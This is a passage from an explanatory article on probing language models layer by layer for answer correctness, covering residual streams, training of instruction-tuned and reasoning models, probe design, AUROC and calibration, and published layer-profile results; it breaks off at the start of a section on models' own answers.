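# Where answer correctness is encoded across layers in reasoning and instruction-tuned language models

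## What does it mean for a layer to encode the correctness of an answer?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some of its answers are wrong, and these often read as fluently as the right ones. But the numbers the model computes while answering can differ between right and wrong answers. To test for this, a researcher can record those numbers for several thousand questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and train a small classifier to predict the marks from the numbers. The classifier often does well on questions not used in training. Researchers call such a classifier a probe, and a probe that predicts whether the model's own answer is right is a correctness probe. Since a model has dozens of layers, researchers can train a separate probe on each one to see which layers' numbers best predict correctness.

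The result may depend on how developers trained the model. Instruction-tuned models answer a request directly or after a short explanation. Reasoning models first write a long chain of thought, in which they try approaches, check steps and sometimes start again.

### Hidden states and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the text. The model looks up the initial vector, called an embedding, in a table, and each layer then revises it. A hidden state is the vector for one token after one layer. Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore gives 32,000 hidden states, so a claim about where the model encodes something has to name both a layer and a token.

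Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the hidden states of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each token separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector and leave the old contents in place. If *h*₀ is the embedding and *u*₁ is everything that layer 1 adds, the hidden state after layer 20 is

*h*₂₀ = *h*₀ + *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*₂₀

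This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the latest token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

A layer can therefore carry information that it did not compute. Suppose layer 12 computes a quantity that separates right answers from wrong ones. Its contribution *u*₁₂ stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it, so a probe may find the same quantity at layers 13, 20 and 31. Attention at layer 20 may also have copied the quantity from an earlier token, where layer 9 had computed it. In a long chain of thought, the information may even come from the text itself. If the model wrote "that checks out" two sentences ago, the verdict enters through the embeddings of those words. A good probe score at layer 20 shows only that the information was present by that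 layer.

### How the two kinds of model come about

Reasoning and instruction-tuned models both start from a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes pretraining on about 15 trillion tokens, followed by several rounds of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses. Many of these come from rejection sampling, in which the model writes typically 10 to 30 responses to a prompt and a reward model trained on human preferences picks the best. Direct preference optimisation then raises the probability of responses that annotators preferred, relative to those they rejected. The smallest resulting model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The final responses in its fine-tuning data average 310 tokens, and those in the reasoning and tool use category average 302, so the model learned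 to write brief explanations.

Reasoning models come about by reinforcement learning or by distillation, and correctness enters the two procedures differently. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied reinforcement learning to a base model with 671 billion parameters, built by their company, DeepSeek. For each problem in mathematics, coding or logic the model wrote 16 outputs. A rule-based checker rewarded a right final answer and the use of markers around the reasoning, while the reasoning itself went ungraded. The algorithm converts each reward *r* into an advantage,

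*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable. If 4 of the 16 outputs are right and all have the proper format, each right output gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Correctness is thus part of the training signal itself. On a 2024 American school mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its outputs grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. The team called this model DeepSeek-R1-Zero; DeepSeek-R1 came out of a longer sequence that alternates supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

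Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 samples for two or three passes, without any reinforcement learning. Some 600,000 of the samples were reasoning traces from an R1 checkpoint, kept only if they ended in a right answer. The samples average 5,355 tokens, roughly seventeen times the length of the Llama responses. Since this stage doesn't reward right answers, a distilled model's information about correctness comes from the filtered traces and whatever the starting model already had. Instruction-tuned models can also learn from a larger model, as when the Llama Team used their largest model to improve the smaller ones in post-training, but the training responses differ in length and in how much trial and checking they contain.

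Many comparisons rest on one pair of models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but sources disagree about which model the distilled one was trained from. NVIDIA's model card lists Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Guo and colleagues, who trained the distilled model, list the base model Llama-3.1-8B, and *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does too. The developers' own account deserves more weight. On that account, the two models were trained separately from the same base, so a difference between their layers may come from either model's training and cannot be read as the effect of adding reasoning to the instruction-tuned model.

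Comparisons with the rest of the DeepSeek series need the same care. The 70-billion-parameter Llama version does start from an instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen version starts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, so anyone who compares it with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is also comparing two different bases. Using a matched pair, in which both models have the same architecture and size and the same or nearly the same base, removes only some of these differences.

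### Five prediction targets

Researchers use "correctness" for several labels that a probe can learn to predict, and these labels can differ for the same problem. Suppose a model is asked to compute 17 × 24. It writes that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, but adds them incorrectly and answers 398. On ten further attempts, it gives the right product, 408, eight times.

| Target | What fixes the label | Label in the example |
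|---|---|---|
| Is the model's own answer right? | The question and this particular answer | Wrong |
| Which answer is right? | The question alone | 408 |
| Which answer will the model give? | The model's output, right or wrong | 398 |
| Is a stated sentence true? | The sentence | "17 × 4 = 68" is true |
| Is the problem solvable? | The question, and in one usage the model's success rate | Solvable |

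The label for the model's own answer can change from one attempt to the next, and even within one attempt. Zhang and colleagues predicted the correctness of intermediate answers, which a reasoning model states in its chain of thought before the final answer. They split each chain into chunks that end in an intermediate answer and had another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compare each answer with the reference. If the model in the example had written 398, then "wait", then 408, that one attempt would have supplied both a wrong answer and a right one.

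Which answer is right does not depend on what the model writes. To measure this target, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, train a linear classifier to score question-and-answer pairs. For each question, they pair every right candidate with every wrong one and compute the share of pairs in which the right one scores higher. If the right answer to a multiplication question is 408 and the wrong candidates are 398, 418 and 428, a classifier that scores 408 above two of the three gets 2/3. Their main study covered about 1,700 factual questions and three instruction-tuned models of seven to nine billion parameters, with 1,000 sampled answers per question. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in the 1,000 samples.

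On easy questions, it is hard to tell whether a layer encodes the correct answer or only the answer the model is about to choose. If a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, a probe that detects only the model's upcoming choice will also be right on 95 of them. Only the five questions the model gets wrong can show that the probe is detecting the choice and not the correct answer.

Even if linear probes can predict both which answer is right and which answer the model will choose, a linear probe may still fail to predict whether the model's choice is right. Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and the hidden state contains two numbers. The first is +1 if A is right and −1 if B is right. The second is +1 if the model will choose A and −1 if it will choose B. A linear probe can read either number perfectly. The model's answer is right when the numbers match, at (+1, +1) and (−1,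 −1), and wrong when they differ, at (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). These two pairs of points are the diagonals of a square, and no straight line separates one diagonal from the other, so a linear probe restricted to these numbers cannot separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

Researchers who study the truth of stated sentences usually supply the sentences themselves, and the model may never have produced them on its own. A failed solution can also contain true sentences, such as both partial products in the example. Solvability can mean either that a problem has an answer at all, which "17 times some number" does not, or that a given model solves it in a stated share of attempts. In both cases the label applies to the problem, so it cannot distinguish the attempt that ended in 398 from the eight that ended in 408.

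### From image networks to answers

Layer-by-layer probing began with image-recognition networks. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a linear classifier to the features at each of many layers without changing the networks. Their probes predicted the class of the image, but they noted that probes could predict other labels too. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier to predict from a language model's hidden states whether a sentence is true. Burns and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used no labels. They paired each statement with its negation and looked for a direction in the hidden states that classifies one as true and the other as false. Zhang and colleagues describe their work as extending this research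 to the intermediate answers a reasoning model reaches before its conclusion.

### Present, readable and used

To say that a layer "encodes" correctness can mean three things of very different strength. The weakest is that the information is present: some function of the hidden states, however complicated, would recover the label. Alain and Bengio illustrate how little this demands with a photograph of a lion and the raw bytes of its file. The bytes contain at least as much information as the picture, but nobody could make out the lion from them in time to run. They also cite the data processing inequality. If *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, then

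*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Processing cannot add information about the input. The text "17 × 24 = 398" already settles that the answer is wrong, so the label is present in the embeddings before layer 1 has done anything. The inequality holds for the hidden states of all tokens taken together. A single token's hidden state can gain information from layer to layer, because attention brings it in from elsewhere in the text.

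A stronger claim is that the information is linearly readable. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a learned weight and adds the results to a learned constant, giving *w* · *h* + *b*. The label is linearly readable if this sum predicts it better than chance on new questions, which means that little further computation is needed to extract it. Layers can make a label easier to read even without training. Alain and Bengio saw probe error fall from 8% to 2% across the layers of a small digit-recognition network with random weights. A label may also be present when a linear probe fails to predict it, as with the two diagonals above.

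The strongest claim is that the model uses the information, so that altering that part of the hidden state changes the output accordingly. A probe score cannot establish this, because the probe is not part of the model and later layers may not use the direction it found. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode correctness but fail to exploit it. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers have to intervene, for instance by copying a hidden state from one run into another (activation patching) or by adding a vector to the hidden state during generation (steering).

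Most reports that a layer encodes correctness rely on probes, so they support the claim that correctness can be read from the layer's activations. For layer 20 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this means that a weighted sum of the 4,096 activation values at a specified token predicts better than chance whether the model's own answer to a new question is right.

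## How is correctness measured layer by layer?

Most studies train correctness probes in much the same way, but their choices at each step can change the layer profile, the curve of probe performance against depth.

### Generating and grading answers

The researcher gives the model questions with known answers and saves what it writes. If the model always picks the most probable next token (greedy decoding), each question yields one answer. If it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the same question can yield both right and wrong answers. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write code and kept only programming problems that a model solved on some attempts and failed on others. It compared attempts at the same problem, so a probe could not score well merely by telling easy problems from hard ones. Only 56 of the 180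 problems that Qwen2.5-Coder attempted eight times each had both outcomes, so the rest could not be used.

A length limit can also distort the sample. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) lists limits of 512 tokens for a chain of thought and 1,024 for a full response. One of its nine models is a 7-billion-parameter distilled reasoning model. The samples that DeepSeek used to train such models average more than 5,000 tokens, so many of that model's chains probably hit the limit before they reached an answer.

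Grading is easiest for code, which either passes or fails its unit tests. For mathematics, a program or a second language model compares the answer with a reference. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) checked 200 automatic grades by hand and agreed with 195. In the other five cases, the program had marked a correct mathematical answer wrong because of its formatting.

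Bad labels can inflate a probe's score. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted a step in the reasoning of Gemma-2-9B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google, and trained probes to predict how the model would react. The probes reached 99.9% accuracy when the labels came from a keyword rule, but the same probes on the same hidden states reached only 75.0% when the labels came from another language model. The keyword labels had depended on the type of corruption, which the probes had learned to recognise.

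### Choosing a token and storing its hidden states

Researchers usually read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, at the end of the answer, or at several points along a chain of thought. At the end of the prompt, the model has not written anything yet, so its hidden state is the same for every attempt at the question. If the model gets 17 × 24 right on eight attempts out of ten, a probe on that state can at best predict the 80% success rate.

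The hidden state at the end of the answer can also reflect the answer and the steps that led to it. For long chains of thought, Zhang and colleagues used the hidden state at the last token of each chunk, giving one per intermediate answer. Miglani and colleagues instead averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in the response.

Ending sentences with a full stop can affect a classifier's accuracy at layer 0, before any layer has computed anything. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) compared true and false sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". If every sentence ends in a full stop, the last token is always the same, so its embedding contains no information about truth and a layer 0 classifier performs exactly at chance. Without the full stop, the last token is "star" or "planet", and layer 0 classifiers did slightly better than chance on average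 across six models.

Layer 0 is therefore a useful check. Ghosh and colleagues, who read the last token of the prompt, required probes on the embeddings to perform close to chance and dropped one model-task combination that failed. They also found that an early version of their software kept recording after the prompt ended, so their "before the answer" data included hidden states from the answer.

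Storing activations from every layer takes little space. Llama-3.1-8B produces 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers per token across its layers, so storing one token for each of 1,000 answers takes about 131 million numbers. Some researchers still keep only one layer. Zhang and colleagues stored only the last, so their results show that correctness is readable there but not where it first becomes readable.

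### Training one probe per layer

The usual probe is logistic regression. It turns the weighted sum of a hidden state *h* into a probability that the answer is right:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce the average loss, which is −log *p* for each right answer and −log(1 − *p*) for each wrong one. This loss is largest for confident mistakes. The researcher repeats this at each layer.

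With 4,096 weights and only 300 answers, logistic regression can almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and test the probe on questions it was not trained on. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been tested. All attempts at one question should stay in the same part, because otherwise the probe can memorise which questions the model tends to get right. In Jia and Mu's data, keeping them together changed accuracy by less than two percentage points, but the risk grows with the number of attempts per question.

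Probe results also depend on the number of training labels. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 32 to a million labelled statements to predict whether each statement was true. A probe that read all layers and tokens needed about 8,200 labels to achieve half of its possible improvement over chance on the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters), but only about 240 on the largest (72 billion). Probes on one token at one layer approached their limit with fewer labels. These were base models, and the statements were not their own answers, but low scores across layers in a correctness probe may likewise mean only that the probe had too few training examples.

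A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe puts a small hidden layer between the hidden state and the output:

*p* = σ(*w*₂ · ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁) + *b*₂)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the probe combine numbers in ways a weighted sum cannot. In the earlier example, *x* represents which option is right and *y* which option the model will choose, each +1 or −1. An MLP can compute ReLU(*x* + *y*) + ReLU(−*x* − *y*), which is 2 when they match and 0 when they differ, so it can predict whether the choice is right where a linear probe fails. The drawback is that the MLP, not the model, then makes the comparison. Zhang and colleagues searched over hidden layer sizes, including no hidden layer, and many of the selected probes were linear.

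An attention probe learns which tokens to read. It has a query vector *q* that sets the weight of each token *j*, and a vector *v* that does the work of *w*:

score = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ (*v* · *h*ⱼ), where *a*ⱼ = exp(*q* · *h*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*q* · *h*ₖ)

*ReLope* (2026) describes an attention probe that predicts answer correctness. Its *q* starts near zero, so all tokens have about the same weight at first, and training then shifts weight towards the informative ones. Learned weighting can make a large difference in long chains of thought. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), an attention probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer to multiple-choice questions with 88% accuracy, compared with 32% for a linear probe.

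The last step is to plot each probe's test score against relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers. In *Hidden Error Awareness*, layer 27 was the best in both Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36, so the relative depths are 96% and 75%.

### Scoring a probe

If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a probe that always predicts "right" is 90% accurate even though it can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Most researchers therefore report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

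Suppose a probe gives three correct answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three incorrect answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one gives nine pairs. The correct answer scores higher in eight of them, all except the pair with scores of 0.4 and 0.6. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, which here is 8/9, or about 0.89.

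AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all six scores would leave it at 0.89, although the probe would now give its best correct answer only a 45% chance of being right. Calibration error measures whether the probabilities can be taken at face value. The common version, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into bins by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

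ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right − average prediction|

If a probe gives 50 out of 200 answers a probability of about 0.8 of being right, and 35 of the 50 are right, that bin adds 0.25 × |0.7 − 0.8| = 0.025 to the expected calibration error.

A probe can have a low ECE and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. If 28% of answers are right, a probe that gives every answer a probability of 0.28 has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Ghosh and colleagues found a milder case on 842 questions. The confidence that models stated in words had a lower ECE than the agreement among ten sampled answers (0.037 against 0.070), but agreement was about twice as good at separating questions with different success rates.

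When a probe is applied to new questions, its calibration can also worsen much more than its ranking of answers. Zhang and colleagues tested probes for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on competition problems from the AIME. A probe trained on AIME problems had an AUROC of 0.80 and an ECE of 0.10. A probe trained on MATH, a set of mostly easier problems, ranked the answers almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.76, but its probabilities were far less accurate, with an ECE of 0.28.

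### Why the best layer looks better than it is

Many papers report the highest point of the layer profile. If the researcher finds that point on the same test questions that supply the score, the score is too high on average. The size of the problem depends on how much an AUROC varies by chance. For a useless probe tested on *m* right and *n* wrong answers, the standard error is

√((*m* + *n* + 1) / (12*mn*))

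With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, this is √(201 / 120,000), or about 0.04. A single useless probe exceeds 0.58 about once in 40 tests. With 32 independent useless probes, one for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that at least one exceeds 0.58 is 1 − 0.975³², or about 55%. The best of the 32 exceeds 0.62 one time in 20. A researcher who published only the best layer's score could therefore present noise as evidence that the layer encodes correctness.

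Layers in a real model are correlated. Layer 20, for example, gets most of its residual stream from layer 19, so probes on the two layers tend to make the same mistakes. Testing 32 layers therefore gives fewer than 32 independent chances of a high score by luck. If the 32 probes varied only as much as eight independent ones, and none could predict correctness, the highest score would average 0.56, compared with a little over 0.58 for 32 independent probes.

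Vicidomini measured how much choosing the best layer inflates AUROC in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 45 pairs of true and false sentences. The whole analysis, including the search through 29 layers, was repeated 200 times with "true" and "false" randomly swapped within pairs. Although these labels were noise, the best layer's AUROC averaged 0.588, with a 95th percentile of 0.664. The best of 29 independent probes on a sample of that size would average about 0.62, so correlation between layers seems to reduce the inflation, though the comparison is rough because the sentences are paired. With the real labels, the best layer reached 0.938, far more than selection could explain.

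Researchers can also avoid the bias by choosing the layer on separate data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses it using only training examples, so the choice cannot inflate the test scores. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) gives a rough idea of the bias's size when the signal is real. It probed for spelling information at 12 layers per model, and picking the best layer on the test data raised accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019 compared with picking it on held-out data. Selection can therefore fully explain an AUROC of 0.58, but it explains very little of an AUROC of 0.90.

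The layer where AUROC peaks is less certain than the peak AUROC itself. Miglani and colleagues probed six diffusion models, which write code by repeatedly revising a partly masked text, and chose each model's peak layer using the same scores they reported. In a second set of profiles, five of the six models peaked at a different layer, but the range of peak AUROCs was similar, at about 0.68 to 0.82 compared with 0.67 to 0.81 in the first set. A broad plateau would produce this pattern. If ten neighbouring layers all have a true AUROC of 0.80 and each measurement has a standard error of 0.03, chance largely determines which layer scores highest. Unless a profile has a sharp peak, it is safer to report a range of layers.

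### Where does the signal begin?

Other researchers report the onset, the first layer where a probe beats a chosen threshold. They often require several layers in a row to pass, to guard against a lucky score at one layer. Correlation between layers weakens this safeguard, because a lucky score at layer 3 is likely to continue at layers 4 and 5.

Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, tested such rules on artificial data with 65 stages, in which a weak signal began at stage 20. When neighbouring stages were strongly correlated, a rule that required three stages in a row put the onset at stage 1, while a rule that required five correctly put it at stage 20. Both rules were correct when the signal was strong. The researchers then tested the rules on a model that predicts protein structures, shuffling the labels so that no signal remained. The three-stage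 rule still detected an onset in 12% to 17% of the resulting profiles, and the five-stage rule in 4% to 7%. These rates may not hold for a language model, but its layers also build on one another through a residual stream.

If a probe beats the threshold from the first layer on, the onset is not very informative. For this case, Rahimimovassagh and colleagues define the accumulation depth as the first layer that reaches 90% of the improvement between the first layer and the peak. If the score starts at 0.60 and peaks at 0.80, the accumulation depth is the first layer with a score of at least 0.78.

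Ghosh and colleagues used onsets to compare two kinds of task, factual questions ("retrieval") and mathematics problems ("reasoning"). They tested four instruction-tuned models and one base model from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. None of the five was a reasoning model. The probes read the last token of the prompt. In the analysis they had specified in advance, they measured only five depths, and the onset came 13.64 percentage points of depth later for reasoning than for retrieval. They considered this gap fragile because onsets could take only three values and two late results accounted for more than half of it. They then repeated the analysis at 21 depths.

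| | Five depths | 21 depths |
|---|---|---|
| Planned before any results | Yes | No |
| Onset rule | First AUROC of at least 0.65 | Two consecutive AUROCs of at least 0.65 |
| Combinations of model and task | 22 | 24 |
| How much later reasoning tasks begin | 13.64 points | 21.26 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 2.27 to 27.27 | 9.72 to 33.05 |
| Permutation test | *p* = 0.052 | *p* = 0.004 |

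The finer measurement showed more clearly that onset comes later for reasoning tasks, at about 28% of depth on average, compared with about 7% for retrieval. The two-in-a-row rule adds only modest protection, because depths 5% apart are one or two layers apart in these models. The threshold of 0.65 adds more protection because it is well above chance.

The gap is much harder to interpret. In 9 of the 11 retrieval combinations, the probe at the onset layer did no better than a classifier that used only the words of the question, weighted by how distinctive they are. The early onset may therefore reflect the wording of the questions rather than anything the model has computed about them. Onsets also varied among the reasoning tasks. They lay between 30% and 60% of depth for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but between 5% and 15% for the hardest MATH problems. This is the opposite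 of what we would expect if harder reasoning simply required deeper layers. Without GSM8K, the gap shrinks to 12.63 points, with an interval that begins at 1.31.

These probes predicted self-consistency rather than correctness. Ghosh and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and labelled the question by whether the answers differed in meaning more than was typical for that model and task. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times counts as consistent. The result is therefore about the depth at which a model's self-consistency becomes predictable, and they warn against reading it as the depth at which the model "knows it is right".

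### Three labels, three best layers

The best layer can change with the label even when the model and hidden states stay the same. Jia and Mu repeated their corruption experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 28-layer distilled reasoning model. They changed one of the numbered steps that the model writes after its chain of thought, cut off everything after it and let the model continue. The model could ignore the false step and answer correctly, correct it explicitly, or follow it to a wrong answer. MLP probes predicted these reactions from hidden states around the altered step.

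| What the probe predicted | Best layer of 28 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model ignore the false step? | 9 | 74.6% |
| Does it follow the false step to a wrong answer? | 20 | 89.4% |
| Which of the three reactions occurs? | 24 | 69.9% |

Only the label for following the false step coincides with a wrong final answer, and probes for it work best at 71% of depth. Probes for whether the model ignores errors work best at layer 9, or 32% of depth. The accuracies are hard to compare because the model followed the false step in at most 17% of cases on any of the three datasets, so a probe that always predicted "no" would also have scored well on that label.

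Some of the spread between layers 9, 20 and 24 could be selection noise, especially for the three-way label, where accuracy stayed between 60% and 70% at every layer. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, which has 42 layers, the best layers were 10 for ignoring the step, 28 for following it and 23 for the three-way label (24%, 67% and 55% of depth). Both models therefore show the gap between ignoring and following an error, but only the first shows a late peak for the three-way label. The best layer also depends on the probe and the score. In Gemma, the label for following the error peaked at layer 28 when measured by the accuracy of an MLP and at layer 22 when measured by the AUROC of a linear probe. A model's "correctness layer" is therefore defined only for a particular label, token, probe and score.

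### The logit lens

Researchers can also read a layer without training a probe. After its last layer, a transformer normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by an output matrix *W*, which gives one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same two operations to the hidden state *h*ₗ of an earlier layer:

logit lens at layer *l* = *W* · Norm(*h*ₗ)

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so this leaves out everything the later layers would have added. It shows which token the model would produce if it stopped at layer *l*. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 and found that the predictions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, moved fairly steadily towards the final output from layer to layer.

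The logit lens works less well on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that for BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. Intermediate layers may store information in a form that the output matrix cannot decode. The tuned lens corrects for this with a linear transformation for each layer, trained to match the model's own final predictions. Neither lens needs answers labeled correct or incorrect.

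The logit lens and a correctness probe measure different things. If a model is about to write 398 as the product of 17 and 24, the lens can show at which layer the first token of "398" becomes the leading candidate, but not that the answer is wrong. A correctness probe is trained on answers labeled correct or incorrect, and it can use any direction in the hidden state, including directions that barely affect the next token. A layer may therefore still contain information that the lens fails to show, as *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) also points out. When Jia and Mu applied the logit lens to their continuations, the curves were almost identical for errors the model ignored and errors it followed, although probes could distinguish the two.

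Miglani and colleagues used the output matrix differently, to look up the words closest to the direction their correctness probes had found. In two of the six diffusion models, words such as "wrong" and "incorrect" were among the closest far more often than expected by chance. In the other four, such words were about as rare as for a random direction, but the probes still distinguished passing programs from failing ones.

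## At which layers is correctness readable in instruction-tuned models?

In models that answer directly or after a short explanation, probes usually predict correctness best somewhere between the middle of the network and its last few layers. The best layer depends on the model, the dataset, and whether the probe judges an answer that the researcher supplies or one that the model wrote. Some of the evidence comes from base models and Qwen3 hybrids, which helps separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of size.

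### Judging supplied answers

The widest comparison, *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), covers 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. It uses TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions. The researchers placed a right or wrong answer after each question (teacher forcing), ran the model over the text and stored the hidden state at the last token. They labelled each state by whether the supplied answer was right. Because the models did not write these answers, the results do not show directly whether a probe could detect a model's own mistakes.

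Each question had both right and wrong answers, so a classifier could not identify the right ones from the question's difficulty alone. Cho and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each layer and kept all answers to a question in the same data split. The table numbers layers from 1, not from 0 as the paper does.

| Model | Training | Best layer | Relative depth | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
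| GPT-2 (124M) | Base | 12 of 12 | 100% | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium (355M) | Base | 24 of 24 | 100% | 0.84 |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | Base | 36 of 36 | 100% | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Instruction-tuned | 9 of 16 | 56% | 0.93 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Instruction-tuned | 17 of 28 | 61% | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Instruction-tuned | 16 of 26 | 62% | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Instruction-tuned | 13 of 28 | 46% | 0.97 |
| Qwen2-7B | Instruction-tuned | 21 of 28 | 75% | 0.94 |
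| Mistral-7B | Instruction-tuned | 24 of 32 | 75% | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 17 of 32 | 53% | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 33 of 48 | 69% | 0.95 |

Correctness is most readable between 46% and 75% of depth in all eight instruction-tuned models, and at the last layer in all three GPT-2 models. The AUROCs are far too high to be explained by picking the best-scoring layer. When Cho and colleagues chose the layer on separate data, the AUROC changed by 0.005 for Qwen2-7B and by 0.026 for GPT-2 Large. Which layer is best is less certain, because AUROCs vary by 0.01 to 0.04 between parts of the data, and neighbouring layers may differ by less than that.

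Cho and colleagues also compared the weights of probes from different layers. The layers fall into blocks, and probes within a block use similar directions, with an average similarity of 0.81. They interpret the blocks as phases: early layers extract features of the tokens, middle layers combine meanings, and late layers make correctness linearly readable. This interpretation fits GPT-2 better than Llama-3.2-3B, where the best layer comes before the midpoint.

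### Does the peak move with model size?

Cho and colleagues' table shows that the best layer is at an earlier relative depth in the eight larger models than in GPT-2, but it doesn't support their broader conclusion that the best layer moves earlier as models grow. Within the GPT-2 family, the best layer remains the last one across a sixfold increase in size. Among the eight larger models, the rank correlation between size and the best layer's relative depth is about +0.3. This would mean that the best layer is slightly later in larger models, but eight models are too few to establish a trend.

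The contrast with GPT-2 has several possible causes. Cho and colleagues point out that all their models below one billion parameters are base models and all the others are instruction-tuned, so the effects of size and tuning cannot be separated. The GPT-2 models are also about five years older than most of the others and were trained on much less text.

We can use a large base model to test whether the lack of instruction tuning is enough to push the peak to the end. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) describes linear probes on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B that predicted which candidate answer to a multiple-choice question was right. For each of six benchmarks, the researchers tried all 32 layers and kept the one where the probe did best on validation data.

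| Benchmark | Content | Best layer of 32 | Right candidate scored highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 14 | 69.0% |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | 14 | 84.6% |
| OpenBookQA | Science facts applied to everyday cases | 13 | 79.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday objects and situations | 15 | 72.5% |
| Social IQa | People's motives and reactions | 14 | 64.5% |
| HellaSwag | Plausible continuations of events | 16 | 86.4% |

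Guessing would score between 20% and 33%. The best layers lie between 41% and 50% of depth, close to the 53% that Cho and colleagues found for the instruction-tuned version of the same model on other questions. A base model can therefore peak near the middle, so being a base model doesn't explain GPT-2's late peak. Having too few layers doesn't explain it either, since GPT-2 Large has 36 layers and Llama-3.1-8B has 32. Small, weakly trained models may need most of their layers to compute what larger models have computed by the middle, but neither study tests this.

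Model size has a clearer effect on how well probes perform. Wu and Wei probed seven Qwen2.5 models for the truth of statements. The AUROC of their probe that reads all layers and tokens rose from 0.82 in the smallest model to 0.94 in the largest. For their single-layer probe on the last token, each doubling of model size shrank the gap to a perfect AUROC by about 18%, so an AUROC of 0.80 would become about 0.84 after one doubling and 0.87 after two. All seven are base models, so instruction tuning cannot explain the improvement.

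### Judging the model's own answers

Probe scores are lower, and tend to peak at later layers, when the model wrote the answer itself. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters on TriviaQA (short factual questions), GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MedQA (multiple-choice medical questions). The probe read the second-to-last token, after the model had processed its answer, to predict whether that answer was wrong.

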